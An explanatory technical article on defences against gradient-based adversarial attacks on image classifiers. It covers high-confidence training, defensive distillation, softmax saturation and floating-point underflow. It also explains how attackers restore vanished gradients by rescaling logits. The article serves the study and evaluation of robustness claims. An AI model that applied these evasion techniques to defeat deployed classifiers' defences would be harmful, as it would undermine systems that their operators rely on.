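# High-confidence training as a defence against gradient-based adversarial attacks

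## What is an adversarial attack, and what does it need from the classifier?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial attack is a procedure that changes the picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong class. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) framed the search for such pictures as the mathematical problem of finding the smallest change that moves a given image into another class. Researchers have since proposed many ways of training a classifier so that this search fails. One of them, high-confidence training, makes the classifier assign extremely high confidence to its answers, which interferes with the gradient, a quantity most attacks rely on.

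*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of "slightly". An image x′ is an adversarial example for the image x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and x′ lies within a small distance ε of x, called the perturbation budget. A common measure of distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The common budget is 8/255, which means that no value may move by more than 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses almost the same budget, 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats two images this close as visually identical. The true class has therefore not changed, and a new answer from the classifier is an error.

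An attacker cannot try every possible change to an image, even a small one. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 brightness values. If each value can take 17 levels, there are 17 to the power of 3,072 candidate images, a number with about 3,780 digits. The attacker therefore needs some indication of which changes to try, and usually gets it from the classifier's own output.

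### From logits to a loss

The last layer of a neural classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 4 − 2 = 2. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The decision boundary between cat and dog consists of the images for which those two logits are equal and higher than the fox logit.

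The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. Writing $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $T$ for the temperature, a positive number that divides all the logits first, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the class it predicts, here 0.844. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. The true class here is cat, so the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.170. If the picture showed a fox, the loss would be 3.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss over many pictures, while an attacker changes one picture to raise it, without changing the weights.

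Changing the temperature changes these numbers a great deal:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy loss (true class: cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.000000002 |

Cat remains the most probable class in every row, because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) rely on this property in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they adjust the temperature to correct a model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. In the example, the classifier at T = 1 is well calibrated if about 84 per cent of its predictions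 at confidence 0.844 are right. At T = 0.1 its accuracy is the same but its confidence is close to 1, which would be justified only if the classifier were almost always right.

Ordinary training already pushes networks towards higher confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they measured an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a 110-layer network. They reduced the gap to 1.3 points with a single well-chosen temperature.

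### Following the gradient

The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one brightness value increases. An attacker with access to the network can compute the whole list in one backward pass using backpropagation, the same method used to compute updates in training.

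Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack on it, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. The attacker computes the input gradient at the original picture, throws away everything except the sign of each entry, and moves every brightness value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

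Here $L$ is the loss and $y$ is the true class. With a budget of 8 levels, gradient entries of 0.3, −0.002 and 0.00001 become changes of +8, −8 and +8. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so small gradients alone don't weaken it. But an entry of exactly zero produces no change, and an entry whose sign is flipped by rounding error produces a change in the wrong direction.

Such a crude step works because many small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and every weight has magnitude 0.05. If each value moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 4.8. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by less than 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a much larger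 budget (a quarter of the brightness range) made one of their networks misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images.

Suppose the FGSM step changes the cat picture's logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2.5, 2.9 and 1. At T = 1, the probability of cat falls to 0.37, that of dog rises to 0.55, and the loss rises from 0.17 to 1.00. The picture has crossed the decision boundary. At T = 0.1, the same network also classifies the altered picture as a dog, with a confidence of 0.98. Lowering the temperature of a finished network removes none of its adversarial examples, but it does shrink the loss and gradient at the unaltered picture, where the attacker starts. At T = 0.1, the loss there is two billionths.

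FGSM reads the slope once, at the starting point, and then takes a single large step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a finding that speaks against trusting that slope very far: networks turned out to be markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which also contradicts the linear account of why adversarial examples exist. A more careful attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

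$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker begins at a random point within the budget ε around the original picture. At each round $t$, the attacker computes the input gradient at the current picture $x^t$ and moves each value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Values must also stay between 0 and 255 for the result to be an image. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8, taking seven steps during training and twenty in the hardest test. An attacker can also restart from new random points and keep the best result. If the gradient is zero at a starting point, the steps leave the picture there.

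Both attacks normally follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which has long been the default and depends on the logits only through the softmax. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) defines the $L$ in FGSM as the loss used to train the model, which for a classifier is almost always cross-entropy. An attacker can instead use any function of the network's output, as Carlini and Wagner did with a loss built on the logits.

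### What the attacker knows, and what a failed attack proves

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, so they can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which is either all the class probabilities or just the winning class. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging a defence in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A classifier that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

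Hiding a classifier's weights gives it only weak protection. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who sends pictures to a remote classifier, collects the labels, trains a substitute network on them and runs FGSM on the substitute. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. After 800 queries, 87 per cent of the digits made this way fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 of the brightness range. When the substitute was a logistic regression, a much simpler model, the share was 96 per cent.

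Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under a given attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget, so robust accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks got 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures right. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty steps, as the search for adversarial examples became more thorough.

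Random testing is even weaker evidence of safety. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, but at the time they wrote, the proof techniques mostly applied only to networks designed with such a proof in mind. For other networks, the evidence has to come from serious but failed attempts to break the defence, including adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. Even adaptive attacks can miss weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

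Some evidence does suggest that PGD searches well. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from each of their test sets, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would do much better. But the loss on their networks rose steadily as PGD ran, so the result doesn't show that PGD would search well on a network where the loss has no slope for it to follow.

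### Hiding the gradient or moving the boundary

Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples that the attack looks for. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain it with a thought experiment. If a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture slightly changes those probabilities, and the attacker can use them to move the picture towards "cat". If the same classifier outputs only "airplane", a tiny change to the picture leaves the output the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. But the classifier still labels the same pictures as cats, so an attacker who finds an adversarial example another way, for instance with a substitute network, can still use it.

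A model can lose its gradient without any noticeable change in its ordinary behaviour. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes a function that, when inserted in a network, does little more than round values to 8-bit precision, yet makes the chance of observing a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small. CLEVER, which uses gradients to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a model, then overestimates the network's robustness.

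Such cases are common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Apparent robustness is robust accuracy that disappears once the attack takes account of the defence. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes telling it from a real gain as "nontrivial", since the score under the original attack rises in both cases.

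The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked pictures until it classifies them correctly. OpenAI has called it a brute-force solution. At each training step, an attack searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the weights are then adjusted to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, which takes little computation, and cut their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent; training with random noise of the same size had left it at 86.2 per cent. Goodfellow and Papernot note that a network trained against one-step attacks is usually still vulnerable to iterative ones, and that part of its resistance comes from accidental gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained against PGD, which required several extra gradient computations per training step and reduced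 accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The resulting robustness has held up better than that of most defences. Athalye and colleagues attacked the method a year later, measured 47 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and concluded that it did not depend on obscuring the gradient.

High-confidence training pushes the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 on ordinary pictures that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks, loses numerical accuracy or becomes exactly zero. FGSM and PGD then find few adversarial examples within the budget, so the measured robust accuracy rises. The decision boundary may be further away, or it may only be harder to find.

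## How does a confident prediction take the gradient away?

FGSM and PGD follow the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss. This gradient is the product of the Jacobian of the logits, which measures how fast the logits change with the image, and an error term, which is the difference between the classifier's probabilities and the correct answer. When the classifier is right and very confident, the error term is close to zero, so the gradient is too, however quickly the logits change with the image.

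### The gradient as a product

Let $z$ be the list of logits, $p$ the softmax probabilities and $y$ the one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. At temperature 1 the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{true}} = -z_{\text{true}} + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in the logit $z_k$ raises the logarithm of the sum at the rate $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. If $k$ is the true class, the same increase also lowers the term $-z_{\text{true}}$ at the rate 1. Both cases fit one formula:

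$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, point out that this formula holds for any network architecture, because only the softmax and the cross-entropy loss enter it. The architecture matters in the step from the pixels to the logits. The Jacobian $J$ has one row for each class and one column for each brightness value, so for a CIFAR-10 classifier it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The chain rule gives

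$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}(p - y)$$

For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1, the error term $p - y$ is −0.156 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox. The three numbers sum to zero, as they always do, since the probabilities sum to one and so does the label. The gradient can therefore also take the form

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq \text{true}} p_k \, \nabla_x (z_k - z_{\text{true}})$$

Each term of this sum is a direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true one, weighted by the wrong class's probability. An attacker who follows the gradient of the cat picture pushes towards "dog" with weight 0.114 and towards "fox" with weight 0.042. If the classifier gives both classes almost no probability, both weights are close to zero.

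The Jacobian does not shrink with them, because the softmax comes after the logits and its saturation can't alter how the logits depend on the picture. The Jacobian may even be larger in a saturated network. For example, multiplying every logit by 100 saturates the softmax and also multiplies every entry of $J$ by 100.

### A worked case with two classes

With only two classes, the gradient depends on the probabilities through a single number. If $m$ is the logit margin, the wrong class has probability $1/(1+e^m)$, and the sum above reduces to

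$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \, \nabla_x m$$

| Logit margin m | Probability of the true class | Factor 1/(1+eᵐ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 17 | 0.99999996 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 | 1 − 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 110 | 1 − 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

At large margins, each additional 2.3 units of margin divides the gradient by ten. Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature and then runs it at temperature 1. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that this shrank the gradients used by attacks by a factor of 10³⁰. In the two-class formula, a rise of about 69 in the margin shrinks the gradient by the same factor.

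The formula also shows how far the flat region extends. When the margin is negative, the picture is on the wrong side of the decision boundary and the factor is between one half and 1. So the gradient disappears only around pictures that the classifier gets right by a large margin, and attacks start from such pictures.

A large margin does not mean that the boundary is far away. Suppose the margin changes about linearly within the budget. If the attacker moves every brightness value by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The picture reaches the boundary when

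$$\varepsilon = \frac{m}{\sum_i |\partial m / \partial x_i|}$$

Suppose the margin is 110 and the slopes sum to 5,500, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Closing the margin then takes a change of 110/5,500 = 0.02 per pixel, or about 5 levels out of 255, which is within the usual budget of 8. Dividing all the logits by 100 reduces the margin to 1.1 and the sum of the slopes to 55, so the required change is still 0.02. The classifier's confidence drops from almost 1 to 0.75, but its adversarial examples are unchanged.

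### What the computer does to small numbers

In exact arithmetic, the two-class gradient would keep its direction at any margin, since the factor only changes its length. But computers store numbers with limited precision, which at high confidence changes the gradient's direction and eventually makes the gradient zero.

Most neural networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers. This format can hold positive numbers as small as 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but it keeps only about seven significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.00000012, and software rounds anything between the two to the nearer one.

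Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the others before computing the softmax, which avoids very large exponentials. With two classes, the true class gets $1/(1+e^{-m})$. At $m = 17$, $e^{-m}$ is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the gap between 1 and the next representable number, so the sum $1+e^{-m}$ rounds to exactly 1. The true class then has probability 1, its error term $p - y$ is 0, and its row of the Jacobian drops out of the gradient. The wrong class keeps its probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, because the format can represent a number that small when it isn't added to 1. The computed gradient is therefore $p_{\text{other}} \nabla_x z_{\text{other}}$ instead of $p_{\text{other}} \nabla_x (z_{\text{other}} - z_{\text{true}})$. An attacker who follows it raises the wrong class's logit without accounting for the effect on the true class's logit.

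Suppose that brightening one pixel of the cat picture raises the dog logit at a rate of 0.2 and the cat logit at a rate of 0.5. The cat's margin over the dog then grows by 0.3 per unit, so the attacker should darken the pixel. But the computed gradient contains only the dog logit's +0.2, so the attacker brightens it instead. Where the two logits respond in opposite directions, the computed gradient still has the right sign, so the attack gets weaker without reversing.

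In 32-bit arithmetic, the cat term disappears when the margin passes 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. At temperature 0.1, the cat picture has effective logits of 40, 20 and 10, so its margin is 20 and its loss is computed as zero instead of two billionths. Rounding errors start well before the threshold. At a margin of 15, rounding makes the cat term about 17 per cent too large, which changes the gradient's direction without removing any term.

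The dog term stays nonzero until $m$ is much larger. At $m = 60$ it is 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷, which the format can still store. Near $m = 103$ it falls below the format's smallest positive number and the computer replaces it with zero, which is called underflow. At $m = 110$, every entry of the computed gradient is zero. Some hardware saves time by treating the very smallest numbers as zero, which lowers the limit to about 87. With many classes, each wrong class's term becomes zero once its logit is that far below the top one, and the runner-up's term is the last to do so.

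Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, give the underflow thresholds for the three common formats. The margins at which the true class's probability rounds to 1 follow from the precision of each format:

| Format | True-class term vanishes at a margin of about | Whole gradient underflows at a margin of about |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.64 |
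| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.44 |

The 16-bit row applies to many networks in practice, because people often use 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory. At that precision, a margin of 8, or a confidence of 0.9997, is enough to remove the true class from the gradient. Common software guards against this by computing the softmax in 32 bits even when the other layers use 16. But the gradient must still pass back through the 16-bit layers, where anything much smaller than 6 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero.

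### Attacks that use the sign and attacks that use the size

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient works as well for them as a large one with the same signs. If computers kept both terms of the two-class gradient at full precision, FGSM would produce the same adversarial image at a margin of 60 as at a margin of 3, provided the slopes had the same signs.

The factor of 10³⁰ therefore doesn't fully explain why distillation stopped attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reports that FGSM's success rate on handwritten digits fell from 88.03 per cent on an ordinary network to less than 1.5 per cent on a network distilled at temperature 100. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking every entry equally can't cause that drop. Either the entries had become zero, or rounding had corrupted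 their signs, or the network's boundary had actually moved.

When every entry of the gradient is zero, neither attack moves the picture from its starting point. The experimenter therefore measures accuracy on unaltered pictures, or on pictures with a little random noise, and records it as robust accuracy. Restarting from new random points doesn't help the attack if they all lie in the flat region.

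Attacks that use the gradient's size run into difficulty at smaller margins. Plain gradient ascent multiplies the gradient by a step size and adds the result to the picture. With a slope of 1 and a step size of 1, a brightness value moves by 12 levels at a margin of 3, but by only a hundred-thousandth of a level at a margin of 17. General-purpose optimisers usually stop when the gradient falls below a tolerance, which is taken as a sign of an optimum. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and the same slope, they stop immediately at any margin above 11.5. Some attacks first divide the gradient by its Euclidean length, which removes the dependence on size. However, computing that length requires squaring the entries, and in 32-bit arithmetic the squares underflow at a margin of about 52.

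None of these failures produces an error message. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* describes the same problem inside a network, where sigmoid units can also saturate until the gradient through them rounds to zero.

### Do real networks reach these margins?

Yu and Xu measured the difference between the largest and second-largest logits on CIFAR-10 in three networks, all published as defences. In the network trained with neural level sets, most differences were in the thousands, on a scale reaching 25,000. Differences that large make the gradient zero even in 64-bit arithmetic. The differences were between about 2 and 10 in the network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and below 1 in the one trained with hypersphere embedding. Saturation as strong as in the examples above therefore occurs in some published networks, but far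 from all of them.

They then made a network appear robust without retraining it. At every step of PGD, they rescaled the TRADES network's logits so that the top two differed by a chosen amount, and they repeated the attack with many different amounts. Once the difference passed the underflow threshold, the measured robust accuracy equalled the network's accuracy on unaltered images, 84.9 per cent. The strongest known attacks reduce it to 53.1 per cent. The weights and decision boundary stayed the same throughout, so the entire rise of more than 30 points came from rescaling the logits before the softmax.

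Repeating the test in 16, 32 and 64 bits gave nearly the same curve, except that the point of collapse moved to larger differences, in line with the thresholds. Higher precision also takes a great deal of computation. Yu and Xu conclude that it does not solve the problem, which is clearly correct for a network with margins in the thousands.

### Why a targeted attack still finds a gradient

Defensive distillation stops FGSM, but Katzir and Elovici noticed that it doesn't stop an equally simple targeted attack. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the true class, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack computes the loss as if a particular wrong class were the correct one, and changes the picture to lower that loss.

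Katzir and Elovici reduced the MNIST digits to two classes chosen at random and trained a small network on them, once normally and once with distillation at temperature 30. The distilled network's logits were about 15 times larger. Untargeted FGSM left most pictures correctly classified, but targeted FGSM with the same single step made the network misclassify them. This surprised Katzir and Elovici because, with only two classes, moving away from the true class should be the same as moving towards the other class.

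The formula $p - y$ explains the difference. At a large margin $m$, the probabilities are practically 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. With the true label, the error terms are 1 − 1 and 0 − 0, so both vanish. If the attacker uses the other class as the label, the error terms are 1 − 0 = 1 for the true class and 0 − 1 = −1 for the target. The gradient is then $\nabla_x (z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{target}})$, the full slope of the margin. The untargeted loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is almost flat at large margins, and the targeted loss is $\ln(1+e^{m})$, which is almost equal to $m$. The software must compute the logarithm and the softmax in one operation, because taking the logarithm of a probability that has already rounded to zero makes the loss infinite.

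Katzir and Elovici therefore attribute distillation's success against untargeted attacks to the limits of 32-bit numbers. Training at a high temperature forces the network to produce larger logits, and once the temperature returns to 1, the gradient for the true class becomes too small to store. The original method trains one network and then trains a second on its output. Katzir and Elovici instead trained a single network at a high temperature and reset the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attack were on a par with those of the full procedure, which suggests that the defence depends mainly on the size of the logits.

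They also draw a much broader conclusion, that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making the network unable to learn. They argue that training depends on a strong gradient whenever the output disagrees with the label, and that a targeted attack creates the same disagreement. This argument applies to defences that try to remove the gradient, but it doesn't rule out defences that move the decision boundary, because an attacker with a good gradient still fails if there is no adversarial example within the budget. Adversarial training aims for that outcome, and networks trained that way do learn.

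### Getting the gradient back

An attacker with access to the weights can undo the saturation by dividing all the logits by a positive constant before the softmax. This change of temperature does not alter the predicted classes, so an adversarial example found on the rescaled network is also misclassified by the original. The division has to come before the softmax because multiplying the gradient by a large number afterwards has no effect if its entries are already zero.

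Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked distilled networks by restoring the vanished gradient. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary digit classifier and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. The gradient vanished when they differentiated the distilled network's softmax output, but returned when they first divided the logits by 100.

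Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested the neural-level-sets network in the same way, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD each time. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Another symptom of the missing gradient was that unscaled PGD gave exactly 78.94 per cent robust accuracy at all three step sizes tested, with and without momentum. On networks that have a gradient, changing the step size nearly always changes the score a little.

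Gradients can saturate in quantized networks, whose weights have been reduced to very few bits to save memory, as well as in 32-bit networks with large logits. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) found that quantized networks appeared robust because their gradients vanished, but that attacks that adjusted the temperature succeeded on nearly every picture.

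A single constant doesn't suit every picture, since margins differ from picture to picture and change during the attack. Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), recalculates the scale at every step:

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{s\,z}{\Delta},\; y\right)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, Δ is the current difference between the two largest logits, and $s$ is their difference after rescaling, which Yu and Xu set to about 1. The attacker treats Δ as a constant when differentiating. On the neural-level-sets network, 100 steps of PGD with ordinary cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 79.12 per cent, and the same attack with MIFPE reduced it to 40.06 per cent. The strongest known attacks, with at least 4,900 steps, reduced it to 39.77 per cent.

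Yu and Xu chose the value 1 by experiment. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), they and their colleagues derive the scale that makes the useful part of the gradient largest relative to the rounding error. With two classes, that part is proportional to $s/(1+e^{s})$. A small $s$ makes the numerator small and a large $s$ saturates the softmax, so the maximum lies between them, where $s = 1 + e^{-s}$, at about 1.28. With more classes the best value depends on all the logits, so they recompute it at each step. In their tests, this improved on a fixed value of 1 by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it did very slightly worse on two ImageNet networks. The derivation assumes that the rounding error stays the same size as the gradient shrinks. That is roughly true of the true-class term, where the computer subtracts two numbers close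 to 1, but the other terms keep their seven digits of precision until they underflow.

MIFPE also improves attacks on networks that are far from saturation, where the floating-point explanation is less convincing. It lowered the measured robust accuracy of the hypersphere-embedding network from 61.43 to 53.85 per cent, and that of the TRADES network from 55.21 to 53.22 per cent. Yu and Xu attribute these gains to rounding errors that grow as an image approaches the decision boundary. But 64-bit numbers have rounding errors about half a billion times smaller than 32-bit ones, and switching to them hardly changed the PGD result on the TRADES network. Another effect of the scaling may explain more of the gains. If the logits are close together, the softmax spreads the weights $p_k$ over many wrong classes, and the attack pushes towards all of them at once. Enlarging the logits concentrates the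 attack on the wrong class with the highest logit, which is usually the easiest to reach. Yu and Xu also say that floating-point errors are not the only reason attacks fail.

The attacker can also leave out the softmax and differentiate the logits directly, for example by following $\nabla_x (z_{\text{other}} - z_{\text{true}})$, where "other" is the highest-scoring wrong class. This expression contains no probabilities that could saturate. Croce and Hein used a loss of this form on the neural-level-sets network and found robust accuracies of about 40 per cent, half of those measured with cross-entropy.

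An attack that uses logits can still fail if it weights them badly. An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues chose pixels by summing the gradients of all the wrong logits, and it failed on distilled networks even though it didn't use the softmax. Carlini and Wagner explain that it gave a change from −100 to −90 in the logit of a very unlikely class the same weight as a change of 10 in the logit of the leading class, and that larger logits made this mistake worse.

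Both remedies work only on saturation in the last step of the network. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that computing CLEVER (the robustness estimate mentioned earlier) on logits avoids the saturated output, but not the flat steps of a layer that rounds the picture's brightness values. Such a layer makes the Jacobian zero almost everywhere, and dividing the logits by a constant leaves it at zero.

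## What happened to defensive distillation, the first well-known defence of this kind?

Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in 2015 and reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on handwritten digits from about 95 per cent to below 0.5 per cent. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* described attacks on distilled networks that found an adversarial example for every picture tested.

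### The procedure

Distillation itself is older than the defence. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues devised it to compress a large network into a small one, by training the small network on the probabilities that the large one produces. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size, because they wanted resistance to attack and had no need of a smaller model. They also wanted a defence that left the architecture alone, cost little accuracy and didn't slow down the finished classifier. Their procedure has four steps:

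1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100, before the softmax.
2. Run this network on every training picture, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" replace the original labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
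4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and deploy it.

The last step saturates the softmax. During training, the loss depends only on the logits divided by T, so the network has to make its logits about T times larger than usual to produce the same probabilities. If an ordinary network gives the cat picture logits of 4, 2 and 1, a network trained at temperature 100 needs logits of 400, 200 and 100 to match it. At temperature 1, the softmax receives those logits undivided, so the margin between the top two is 200 instead of 2. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient of the true class's loss underflows to zero at a margin of about 100.

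Real networks follow this rule only roughly. Katzir and Elovici say the logits grow in proportion to the temperature, but the digit classifier that Carlini and Wagner distilled at temperature 100 had logits about 83 times larger than those of an ordinary one. The size of the logits also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean, so the network's output was probably much less saturated for some pictures than for others.

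### The smoothing explanation

Papernot and colleagues explained the defence differently. In their view, distillation smooths the model, so that a small change to the picture has less effect on the output. They started from the derivative of a class's probability with respect to one brightness value $x_j$, which at temperature T is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T} \sum_l p_l \, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}$$

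If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller. They inferred that training at a high temperature makes the network less sensitive, and that the weights keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1. They offered the second inference as an intuition and wrote that it needed further formal analysis.

However, the logits don't stay fixed. Training at temperature 100 makes them, and the differences in the brackets, up to about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. When the temperature returns to 1, the division is gone but the larger differences remain. The derivative is then small only because the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1, while the logits respond to the picture more strongly than before.

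They also expected soft labels to help the network with pictures outside its training set, because these labels show which classes resemble each other. An ordinary label trains the network to be completely confident in one class, even for a 7 that looks like a 1. The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved this benefit. They also pointed out that a perfectly trained second network would reproduce the first, so any benefit of the second round depends on training being imperfect.

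The finished networks were more confident than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues averaged the confidence over all test pictures, counting it as zero when the prediction was wrong. The average rose from 71.85 per cent at temperature 1 to 81.06 per cent at temperature 20. The network trained at temperature 20 classified 81.39 per cent of the pictures correctly, so its average confidence on those pictures was about 99.6 per cent.

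### The original experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine-layer networks that reached 99.51 and 80.95 per cent accuracy respectively before distillation. They attacked the networks with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had developed earlier. In this attack, the attacker picks a wrong class as the target and computes how each pixel's brightness values affect the network's output. The attacker then sets the most useful values to a fixed extreme and repeats the process until the network returns the target class. Papernot and colleagues stopped each search after 112 changed values because they judged that people would notice larger changes.

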